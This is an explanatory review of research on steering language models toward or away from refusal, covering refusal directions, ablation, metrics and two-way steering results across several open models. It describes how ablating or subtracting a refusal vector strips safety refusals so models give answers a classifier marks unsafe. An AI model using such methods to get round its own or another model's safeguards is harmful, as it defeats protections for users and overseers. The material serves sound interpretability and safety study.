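# Reversing refusal steering in language models, and what it shows about where refusal is represented

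## What does it mean to steer a model toward or away from refusal?

Chat models answer most requests but decline some. For example, they usually refuse to help with a crime. Developers train this behaviour into the model during fine-tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Refusal steering changes the behaviour by altering some of the numbers that the model computes as it reads the prompt and writes its reply, without changing the prompt or the model's weights.

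Steering a model toward refusal makes it refuse requests it would normally answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the open chat model Gemma 7B for three physical benefits of yoga. After they added a single vector to its internal state, the model declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Steering a model away from refusal makes it answer requests it would otherwise have refused.

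If a small, known change inside a model reliably makes it refuse or stop refusing, that is evidence about how the model represents refusal. The strength of that evidence depends partly on whether steering toward refusal and steering away from it behave as opposites, and in several respects they do not.

### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. In a transformer, the architecture behind most such models, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token alone, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Both parts read the vector, compute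 something from it and add the result back:

x̃ = x + Attention(x at this and earlier positions)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the value of the residual stream at a particular layer and position.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, so different layers can use different parts of it for different information. A layer's output stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete information.

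Steering relies on this additive structure. Later layers process a vector that a researcher adds the same way they process one that an earlier layer wrote. The structure also makes erasing a vector harder than adding one, because a later layer can write back what the researcher removed.

Chat models wrap every request in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Researchers usually read activations at the markers that follow the request. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at these markers can reflect the whole request. The model predicts the first token of its reply at the last marker. The markers are identical from prompt to prompt, so any difference in their activations between two prompts has to come from the text before them.

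Some direct evidence supports looking here. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that safety decisions in various chat models rely heavily on information gathered in the template region. They trace part of the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusal) to this reliance.

### One vector and three interventions

To find a steering vector, researchers run the model on contrastive prompts, two sets of inputs that differ in one respect. For refusal the usual sets are harmful requests, which the model refuses, and harmless ones, which it answers. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each. At a chosen layer and position they averaged the activations over each set and took the difference:

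r = μ − ν

Here μ is the mean activation on the harmful prompts and ν is the mean on the harmless ones. Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts, such as their topics, and keeps what separates the two sets. Subtracting ν from μ gives the difference-in-means vector, which points from the harmless mean to the harmful mean and whose length is the distance between them. Researchers write r̂ for the unit vector in the same direction.

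Each layer and position yields its own candidate direction, and researchers choose among them by testing how they affect refusal. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the direction does to refusal. Harmful and harmless requests differ in more than the replies they get, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept that a single word could describe.

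Addition puts the vector into the activations of a harmless request, which moves them toward the harmful average:

x′ = x + r

Subtraction uses the same vector with a negative sign and moves the activations of a harmful request toward the harmless average:

x′ = x − r

Many studies, including *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), write steering toward and away from refusal as x + αr, where x is the model's activation and r is a refusal direction. The size of α sets the strength of the steering, and its sign sets whether the model is steered toward or away from refusal.

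Directional ablation works differently. It measures how much of the activation lies along r̂ and takes away exactly that much:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The rest of the activation stays the same. Suppose, for example, that harmful prompts average 10 along r̂ and harmless prompts average 2, so r has length 8. Subtracting r moves every request down by 8, so a request at 10 goes to 2 and a request at 7 goes to −1. Ablation moves both to 0, which isn't necessarily the value that corresponds to "no refusal".

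The blog post that preceded the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), used a hybrid method. It induced refusal by setting the component along r̂ to its average value on harmful prompts, which gave every harmless request the same value along r̂. The paper used plain addition instead.

The interventions also differ in where researchers apply them. Arditi and colleagues add or subtract r at every token position, but only at the layer it came from. They ablate r at every layer and every position, both after attention and after the MLP, so that the model never represents the direction.

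### Sufficient and necessary

Pairing these interventions tests a hypothesis about how refusal works. Under this hypothesis, many different harmful requests lead the model to express one intermediate feature, and the model refuses once that feature is present. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* depicts the feature as a bottleneck through which every refusal has to pass. If this is right, adding the feature when a request is harmless should cause refusal, and erasing it when a request is harmful should prevent refusal. The feature would then be both sufficient and necessary for refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions in 13 chat models.

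A vector can pass a test for sufficiency and fail one for necessity, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes this point about a related technique, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. If either of two components can trigger a behaviour by itself, neither is necessary, because the other still works when one is removed. An experimenter who tests the components one at a time, and only for necessity, will therefore miss both. If the behaviour needs both components, each is necessary but neither is sufficient, so testing them one at a time only for sufficiency will also miss both.

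Ablating a component can make it look less important than it is, because some models contain backup components that take over when a researcher disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

A vector is sufficient for refusal only when the rest of the network is running normally, and it can be called necessary only for the kinds of prompt that somebody has tested. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, therefore treat ablation as complementary evidence of necessity, and they test refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything. A direction that is necessary for one kind of refusal might not be necessary for the other.

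Ablation needs a control as well, since deleting any direction disturbs a model a little. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies derailed replies rather than refusals, used a random direction as a control. Ablating the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the derailment persisted. Ablating the fitted direction removed most of the derailed replies, though 9 survived in one half and 5 in the other, so the behaviour depended largely but not entirely on that direction.

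If a model stops refusing after a researcher subtracts r, the subtraction was enough to prevent refusal, but this doesn't prove that the model needs r to refuse. A strong enough push away from refusal might overwhelm a signal that the model carries somewhere else.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, motivates this kind of steering. The best-known example is from word embeddings, where the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". If refusal, or something close to it, has its own direction, then adding or subtracting a vector along that direction is the natural way to control it.

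In its strong form, the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features this way, and in its weak form, that they represent some of them this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples to the strong form, such as some language models' placement of the days of the week around a circle. The weak form is much harder to refute, because a failure in one case doesn't rule it out. A success with one feature in one model also shows little about other features or models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

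Whether researchers find a linear representation of a feature can depend on how they define it. One study looked at a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that read its activations could tell black pieces from white only 62 to 75% of the time. When the classifiers instead predicted whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Refusal research faces a similar risk, since the concept researchers have in mind may not be the one the model uses.

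Much of the steering literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it. Successful steering shows that moving a model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour, but not whether the model normally stores the concept along that direction and nowhere else.

### Counting refusals

Every result in this field depends on counting refusals, which is not entirely straightforward. People mostly agree on what a refusal is. When annotators labelled replies from five models for *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), they agreed on between 93.8% and 98.4% of each model's replies. But steering studies produce thousands of replies, so researchers need a faster method than labelling by hand.

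The cheapest method is a list of stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used twelve, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted a reply as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. For quick comparisons they skipped the reply altogether and looked at the probability P that the model's first token would be one that typically opens a refusal, expressed as log-odds:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

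Searching responses for stock refusal phrases can misclassify them in both directions. Arditi and colleagues show an altered model that was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that the Earth is round. The response contained no refusal phrase, so a phrase list would count it as compliance, even though it gave no harmful help. Another altered model's response would count as a refusal because it opened with a stock phrase, but it then supplied what it had just declined to give.

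How often a list of refusal phrases fails depends heavily on the models and prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 90.0% agreement between phrase matching and human consensus on replies to XSTest prompts. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found that phrase matching missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones, in a sample of 200 replies from 32 models. In Yang and colleagues' study of a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, phrase matching caught only 36% of the refusals that humans had marked.

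These misses affect the two directions of steering unequally. If steering away from refusal only makes a model's answers vaguer, the stock phrases disappear and phrase matching counts the answers as successes. Phrase matching alone can therefore overstate how completely subtraction or ablation removes refusal.

A second method uses a classifier, a model trained to label text. Some classifiers detect refusal itself. One of these, WildGuard, agreed with human consensus on 96.3% of the same XSTest replies. Others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, detect harmful content. A refusal to explain yoga and a good answer about yoga are both harmless, so a harm classifier can't easily tell them apart. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared methods on fine-tuned models and usually found less over-refusal with Llama Guard 3 than with phrase matching. Harm classifiers are better at detecting refusals of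 harmful requests. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a Llama Guard model caught 84% of these refusals.

The most flexible method is to ask a general-purpose language model to judge each reply. In 95 of 100 cases in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), such a judge matched the human label on whether a model had complied. A judge needs rules for borderline replies, and these differ between studies. Under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a reply that stays on topic but leaves out every usable detail is a refusal. The definition given to annotators for *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts an attempt at the request as a non-refusal even when it comes with warnings, so the same reply could well count as a non-refusal there. *XSTest* has a separate category, partial refusal, for replies that mix refusal and compliance. Differences of a few percentage points between studies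 may be due entirely to these different rules.

Steering adds another source of error, because steering too strongly makes the model's output incoherent. Gibberish contains no refusal and no harmful content, so a metric that ignores coherence would wrongly count it as a clean removal of refusal. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues have their judge rate each reply for coherence too. They count addition as successful only if the reply is a coherent refusal, and ablation only if it is a coherent non-refusal.

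### Three meanings of "asymmetry"

Researchers who report that inducing refusal is not the reverse of removing it may mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others.

Two interventions that remove refusal equally well can still have different side effects on how the model handles ordinary requests. Subtraction and ablation may differ in this way because subtraction shifts every activation by a fixed amount, while ablation removes only the component each activation already has along the refusal direction.

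If a researcher adds the refusal direction r at one layer but ablates it at every layer, the two interventions differ in both the operation and the number of layers it is applied to. If the results differ, either change could be the cause.

Lastly, one vector might be enough to induce refusal, while removing refusal might take several. This would happen if a model had separate routes to refusal, because pushing along any one of them would induce refusal, but ablating any one would leave the others working.

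## Can one vector switch refusal both on and off?

In most open chat models researchers have tested, a single vector can both induce and remove refusal. Which is harder varies by model. The earliest experiments tried only to remove refusal, and the first to try both changed the model's multiple-choice answers but barely changed its written replies.

### First attempts on Llama 2

In August 2023 Nina Panickssery tried to use steering to remove refusal from Llama 2 7B Chat. Meta had trained the model to decline unsafe requests, but it also declined many questions of opinion. Panickssery proposed steering as a way to test models for hidden behaviour. She reasoned that if a small change to a model's activations easily makes it produce unacceptable output, a cleverly written prompt could probably do the same.

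Claude 2 and GPT-4 wrote most of her data, a set of questions that each had one answer that declined and one that responded. She turned every question into a multiple-choice item with the two answers as options A and B, and built the vector from the difference in activations between the declining option and the responding one. Both sides of each pair contain the same question, so its topic cancels out. Arditi and colleagues later contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones instead.

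Subtracting the vector in the middle layers changed many of the model's replies. When Panickssery asked whether it liked cereal, the unmodified model replied that it had no taste buds or personal preferences, while the steered model replied that it loved cereal and ate it every morning. The steered model also claimed to be sad and conscious, and offered opinions on both main US political parties. Some replies were muddled. In its reply about the Democratic Party, the model claimed to have many opinions but kept repeating that it was just an AI.

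She gave examples like these but no refusal rates, so we can't tell how often the method worked. Most of the questions asked for opinions, preferences or feelings rather than for help with something harmful, so the examples mainly show the model dropping its usual disclaimers. In all of them she subtracted the vector, so they don't show whether adding it would induce refusal.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested both directions. (Later papers often cite the conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024); Rimsky and Panickssery are the same person.) They built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, from multiple-choice pairs like those of the earlier experiment. For refusal they used 408 questions to make the vector and another 50 to test it, and measured the average probability that the model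 gave to the refusing option:

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

On multiple-choice questions, one vector moved both models in both directions. Subtraction had the larger effect, partly because a probability of 0.74 can rise by at most 0.26. Converting the 7B model's averages to log-odds makes the two shifts more similar, at roughly −1.4 and +1.0.

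Arditi and colleagues later described the vector as effective for multiple-choice answers but not for long replies, and most of the original data support this. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 7B model's written replies to 50 open-ended questions for refusal, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 with no steering and 4.62 with the vector added. The same rating method did detect steering with the vector for "myopic reward", a preference for smaller rewards sooner, which moved the average from 0.20 to 4.38. The multiple-choice format used to build the refusal vector can't fully explain the lack of effect either, because vectors built from the same format changed written replies for several other behaviours.

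There is some evidence for two-way control. Panickssery and colleagues claim in their introduction that steering changed all seven behaviours in the intended direction, as rated by GPT-4, and their appendix includes an example for refusal at twice the usual strength. Asked for its favourite planet, the model said it had no personal preferences when the vector was added, and chose Earth when it was subtracted. The standard strength may therefore have been too low for refusal. But a single example about planets is weak support for two-way control, and the researchers kept the strength down because stronger steering made the text worse.

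### Both directions in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues showed the effect in full replies and in many more models. Their 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers chose one difference-in-means vector for each model and tested it on 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench dataset and 100 harmless, everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

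Without steering, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests. Directional ablation of the chosen vector sharply lowered the refusal rates. A Llama Guard classifier also classified many of the resulting answers as unsafe, so the models hadn't merely stopped using stock refusal phrases. Adding the same vector to the activations of harmless requests made the models refuse them, as in the yoga example.

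Because the experiment includes ablation, it tests whether the vector is necessary for refusal as well as sufficient. Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the vector at a single layer, which removed refusal too but disrupted the model's handling of harmless text more than ablation did.

### A vector chosen for doing both jobs

With one candidate vector per layer and position, each model had dozens or hundreds of them. Arditi and colleagues chose among these with a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, which they kept separate from the training and test prompts. They gave each candidate three scores:

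- The bypass score is the average refusal metric on the harmful prompts while the candidate is ablated. A low score means that ablation removes refusal well.
- The induce score is the average refusal metric on the harmless prompts while the candidate is added. A high score means that addition induces refusal well.
- The KL score measures how far ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, where it ideally would change nothing.

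They discarded every candidate that had an induce score of zero or less, changed the model's output on harmless prompts too much, or came from the last fifth of the layers. From the rest, they chose the candidate with the lowest bypass score.

Arditi and colleagues therefore selected only from vectors that could both remove and induce refusal, so their experiment can't show how often a vector that removes refusal also induces it. It does show that a vector with both abilities exists in the models they tested. This is informative because the search could easily have failed if inducing and removing refusal depended on unrelated directions. They also tested the chosen vectors on separate prompts, which makes it unlikely that the vectors merely happened to suit the 64 prompts used to select them.

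The chosen vectors varied widely in how strongly they induced refusal, with induce scores ranging from 0.126 for Llama-3 70B to 7.681 for Llama-3 8B. These scores are the log-odds that a reply opens like a refusal. Adding the vector therefore made the probability of such an opening about 53% in the 70B model and more than 99.9% in the 8B model.

These scores average the log-odds of refusal at the first token only, so they aren't refusal rates. An average near zero could come from prompts that are all near even odds or from a mixture of firm refusals and firm compliance. Adding a vector might also be able to push Llama-3 70B further toward refusal than its low score suggests. Arditi and colleagues ranked the surviving candidates by how well they removed refusal, so they may have passed over one that induced it better. They also added each vector at its original length, and a longer one might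 have had more effect.

### From a switch to a dial

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, repeated the two-way test on eight open models with a different intervention and a different vector, which they call the refusal-compliance vector. They use "censorship" as a neutral word for any restriction that training places on a model's output.

They sampled the openings of the model's replies to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts and used them to score each prompt from −1 (full compliance) to 1 (full refusal). They took the average activation on prompts with scores near zero, the grey zone, as the neutral point, h₀. The refusal-compliance vector is the difference between two unit vectors, one pointing from h₀ toward the refused prompts and the other from h₀ toward the answered ones. Prompts with more extreme scores have more weight in both.

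To steer the model, they first move each activation h to the neutral position along the vector and then push it a set distance:

h′ = h − ((h − h₀) · v̂) v̂ + λk v̂

Here v̂ is the unit vector and k is roughly how far along it a fully refused prompt lies. Setting λ to 1 therefore places every prompt about where a fully refused prompt would be, and setting it to −1 places every prompt equally far in the opposite direction. With plain addition, the result depends on where the activation started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) had already criticised plain addition for not accounting for how much refusal is present before steering.

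Cyberey and Evans generated five replies to each test prompt and recorded the average probability of refusal that the WildGuard classifier assigned to them. On JailbreakBench and Alpaca the results were:

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, λ = −1 | Harmless requests, before | Harmless requests, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
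| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The vector could both suppress and induce refusal in all eight models, but how well it did one didn't predict how well it did the other. When steered away from refusal, Qwen 7B kept the most refusals of harmful requests, yet it refused almost every harmless request when steered toward refusal. Llama 2 7B lost nearly all its refusals of harmful requests when steered away from refusal, but refused fewer than half of the harmless ones when steered toward it.

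The results also depended on the prompts. On XSTest's safe prompts, which superficially resemble unsafe ones, the same push toward refusal raised Llama 2 7B's refusal score from 0.32 to 0.84, a much larger increase than on Alpaca. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, steering away from refusal still left the score at 0.28, compared with 0.06 on JailbreakBench. A description of how steerable a model is therefore needs to specify the prompts and the steering direction.

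Between the two extremes, refusal rose gradually as Cyberey and Evans increased λ in steps of 0.2. Harmful replies became less likely as refusal rose, which suggests that the models were actually answering the requests when they stopped refusing. At λ = 0, which removes the signal for both refusal and compliance, the models refused about half the time, but when Arditi and colleagues ablated their vector, refusal mostly disappeared. One difference is that Cyberey and Evans set their zero point at the average for prompts that the model might either refuse or answer.

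### Political refusals and reasoning models

A model can withhold information without refusing outright. Cyberey and Evans found this in three reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. They gave the models 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 prompts on topics that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable.

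On the political prompts, the models often skipped their chain of thought. The two larger models did so about 75% of the time and the smallest about 60%. On harmful requests, no model skipped it much more than 5% of the time. The models nearly always skipped it when they refused a political prompt, but they also skipped it in many cases where they didn't refuse. The 7-billion-parameter model replied to about 44% of the political prompts with neither a chain of thought nor a stock refusal phrase. Such replies often followed the Chinese government's position.

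Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression" and built a second vector for it by contrasting prompts where the model began to reason with prompts where it ended its reasoning immediately. Steering along this vector made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to skip its reasoning in one direction and more likely to reason in the other. At the neutral point, it was about equally likely to do either.

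This shows clear two-way control over whether the model reasons, but the evidence that steering also removes refusals consists of sample replies. In one, the model listed reasons why the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject, after refusing to discuss it without steering. A vector for refusal phrases alone could miss this kind of censorship, since many censored replies contain no such phrase.

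García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, measured refusal rates in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a much larger reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. Phrase matching didn't work on their models, which could refuse by changing the subject or writing a paragraph of official-sounding praise. They therefore used another language model as a judge, and it counted such evasions as refusals. By this standard, the unsteered model refused 92.35% of 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics.

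They compared several ways of computing the vector. The simplest was the ordinary difference in means. Another, the ridge mean difference, adjusts that difference for how much activations vary anyway:

v ∝ (Σ + cI)⁻¹ (μ − ν)

In this formula, μ and ν are the mean activations on refused and answered prompts, Σ is the covariance of the activations on answered prompts, I is the identity matrix, and c is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the difference between the means along directions where answered prompts vary widely, because a difference along those directions is weak evidence of refusal. The most elaborate version also gives more weight to clear refusals and clear answers, and measures both groups from a neutral point like the one in *Steering the CensorShip*.

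With this last vector, and a training set that included mathematics, code and ordinary conversation, political refusals fell from 92.35% to 23.82%. García-Ferrero and colleagues count this as complete removal because they had judged a refusal rate of 30 to 40% reasonable for the set, since some of its prompts encourage insurrection or other acts with severe legal consequences. The model still refused 99 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the same number as before. It also mostly kept its general abilities, though its score on a set of engineering questions dropped from 76.88 to 67.70.

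Two models with 4 billion parameters lost more of their safety refusals. Steering cut their political refusals to about a third of the prompts, but it also cut their refusals on JailbreakBench, from 98% to 78% in one model and from 99% to 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents different kinds of refusal separately, whereas the smaller ones represent them together. Their results only partly support this, because seven of the eight combinations of vector and training set they tried on the 80-billion-parameter model also weakened its safety refusals, to between 81% and 92%. A large model may make the separation possible, but the researchers still needed the right vector to reduce political refusals without weakening safety refusals.

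The same vector could also increase refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues added it while the model answered questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. Without steering, the model refused 25% of these questions. Moderate steering raised the figure to nearly 50% with little effect on 100 general prompts, and stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest rise in refusals of these prompts. When they aimed for 100%, the model also refused most general prompts and became largely unusable.

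Removing refusal was therefore more selective than inducing it in this study, although the tests aren't strictly comparable. The removal test used Chinese politics and checked for damage to safety refusals, while the induction test used world politics and checked for refusals of ordinary questions. The spillover may occur because adding the vector moves every activation by the same amount, whatever the topic. A vector large enough to make the model refuse the political questions it answers most readily may also make it refuse questions about anything else. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest combining the vector with a gate that turns steering on only for certain prompts.

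The method also uses a different step size for each sign, although the direction is the same. The researchers estimated one scale from refused prompts and another from answered ones, so equal positive and negative settings may not move the activations equally far.

A vector can have a component in every dimension of the residual stream and still define a single direction. García-Ferrero and colleagues' vector draws on many of these dimensions, and its ten largest entries make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. They see this as a challenge to the idea that refusal lies along a single direction, but it doesn't count against that idea. Evidence for several directions would have to show that different vectors control refusal independently.

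Yang and colleagues tested simple steering on another reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They added and subtracted a difference-in-means vector, and concluded that chain of thought disrupts this kind of control. Their result doesn't contradict *Refusal Steering*, which achieved its best result with a more refined vector, applied gently at many layers.

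### Replications in 2026

By 2026 the two-way experiment had become a standard starting point for work on other questions. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) runs it on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B before examining how the vector acts inside them. It measures both directions by the share of replies that get past refusal, which makes the two effects easier to compare than in studies that score them differently. Steering away from refusal should raise this share on JailbreakBench, and steering toward refusal should lower it on Alpaca.

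*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tests only steering toward refusal, but it distinguishes refusals of unsafe requests from refusals due to lack of knowledge. Adding a vector for either kind generally made models refuse more of the prompts they had previously accepted. The effect varied substantially between model families and was largest in Llama. In one matched pair of prompts, a vector specific to lack of knowledge made the model refuse by citing what it didn't know, while one specific to safety made it refuse by citing harm.

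*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the two-way result for harmful requests and extends the method to ambiguous questions and gaps in the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, noting that many steering studies mainly test addition, and that successful addition doesn't by itself show that one direction gives reliable control. This applies to several of the replications, which steer both ways by adding or subtracting a vector and never ablate it.

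The models in these experiments are also modest by late-2026 standards. Qwen3-Next, the largest of the recent ones, dates from 2025, and most of the others have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Steering requires changing a model's activations while it runs, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the strongest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

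## Does an opposite push undo an earlier one?

An opposite push is certain to cancel an earlier one only if the model has computed nothing in between. The two-way experiments don't test pushing both ways in the same run, because they steer a model toward refusal in one run and away from it in another. "Undoing" can also mean bringing refusal back after erasing its direction, which researchers have done only partly. It can also mean removing a refusal that came from somewhere else, such as an instruction in the prompt. The direction that removes ordinary safety refusals does little against refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything.

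### Cancelling a push

If a researcher adds r to an activation x and then subtracts it at the same layer and token, the result is x + r − r = x. The model never computes anything from x + r, so its reply can't change. This is true of any vector in any model, so we can't learn anything about refusal from it.

The result is different when some layers run between the two pushes. Suppose that a block of layers reads the activation x and adds g(x) to it, so that the unsteered output is x + g(x). Adding r before the block and subtracting it afterwards gives:

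(x + r) + g(x + r) − r = x + g(x + r)

Compared with the unsteered output, what remains is:

g(x + r) − g(x)

The subtraction removes r, but it doesn't remove what the layers wrote because r was there.

For example, take an activation with only two numbers. The first is the component along the refusal direction, and the second makes an apology more likely as it increases. A harmless request starts at (2, 1), and r is (8, 0). Suppose the block raises the second number by however much the first exceeds 5. Without steering, the block adds nothing, and the output is (2, 1). Adding r before the block raises the first number to 10, so the block adds 5 to the second and the output is (10, 6). Subtracting r afterwards gives (2, 6). The refusal component is back to 2, but the model is still more likely to apologise than it was without steering.

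The layers may also change the activation along the refusal direction itself. Suppose the block instead halves the first number. Without steering, that number goes from 2 to 1. With steering, it goes from 10 to 5, and then to −3 when we subtract 8. The block had already removed half of the push, so subtracting all of it goes too far and leaves the request further from refusal than without steering.

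An opposite push at a later layer can therefore undercorrect or overcorrect for the earlier one. The size of the error depends on how the layers in between process r, which can only be determined by experiment.

### Counter-steering at a later layer

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would add a refusal vector at one layer and subtract it at a later one. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) came closest in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using vectors for simple word tasks, such as putting a verb into the past tense or translating a word into Spanish. They added each vector at its usual layer in a Qwen or Llama model and subtracted it at progressively later layers. If the layers in between had turned the push into a lasting representation of the task, its effect should have survived the subtraction.

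In all 14 cases tested, subtracting the added vector before the late layers eliminated its task-specific effect. Much of the effect remained only when the vector was subtracted at about layer 22 of 28 or later in Qwen, or about layer 18 of 32 or later in Llama. By then, unrelated comparison vectors were also affecting the answers, so even the part that survived may not have been a representation of the task. In the formula, g(x + r) − g(x) contributed little to the task effect until late in the network.

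Refusal vectors may behave differently from word-task vectors. In the two cases where Shih and colleagues compared sizes, the word-task vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that a correct prompt normally causes at that layer. When they shrank the vectors to the normal size, they had almost no effect. A difference-in-means refusal vector works at its original length, which is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Because this is closer to a change the model makes by itself, later layers may be more likely to process it in their usual way and write a lasting change.

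An early push may also change later layers in a new direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured the change that an early steering vector for reasoning caused in later layers and found it nearly orthogonal to those layers' own steering vectors. If the same is true of refusal, subtracting a later layer's refusal vector would leave most of the early push's effect in place.

The closest experiment on refusal itself started with a different vector. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, contrasted prompts that gave a model a compliant persona with prompts that gave it the opposite one. Adding the resulting vector greatly reduced refusals of 313 harmful prompts, although more than half of Llama's replies became degenerate rather than harmful. Zhong and Li then kept the push in place and ablated the persona direction at a single layer. The table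 shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused:

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona push only | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Push, with ablation two layers earlier | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Push, with ablation at the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Push, with ablation two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Push, with ablation four layers later | 49.8 | 38.3 |

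Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls refusal within a narrow band of late layers. But an ablation two layers before the push can't remove it, because the push hasn't happened yet. An ablation at the same layer removes the whole push before any other layer can process it, so its success isn't evidence about later layers. Only the last two rows show whether the push can be undone after other layers have processed it. In Llama, the ablation restored most refusals after two layers and about half after four, as one would expect if each layer adds more that the ablation can't remove. Qwen shows a similar drop between two and four layers. Ablating a random direction two layers after the push restored almost nothing in either model.

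Zhong and Li also tried to offset the persona push by adding a refusal vector. This failed when they added it several layers before the push. When they added it two layers after, the refusal rate rose to 42.8% in Llama and 69.6% in Qwen, and also adding it at one more layer raised Llama's rate to 65.5%. The two vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the refusal vector must have offset the persona vector's effect on the replies without cancelling the vector itself.

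This may not have brought back the models' normal refusals. A refusal vector can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so a higher refusal rate doesn't show that the model is again responding to harm in the request. Some of the refusals were also incomplete. With the refusal vector at two layers, phrase matching counted 65.5% of Llama's replies as refusals and Llama Guard classified 53.7% as unsafe, so at least 19% were in both groups.

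### Reversing course in the middle of a reply

The effect of a push can also persist through the text after the push is removed. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", those words stay in its context, and every later token can attend to them. The model doesn't normally recompute the activations at earlier tokens, so those stay the same too. If a researcher reverses the steering at the tenth token of a reply, the first nine tokens and their activations still reflect the original push.

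Even a very short push can have a lasting effect. In an example from *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), steering a model toward refusal only at the last token of the prompt led it to begin its reply with "Sorry" and complete the refusal. Across four models and five tasks, steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token. In some tasks, the effect appeared long after the push, in the format of the answer the model gave after reasoning.

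Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations. The push may alter an internal state that persists through the reply, or it may change the first few words, which then influence the rest. Their experiments can't distinguish between them.

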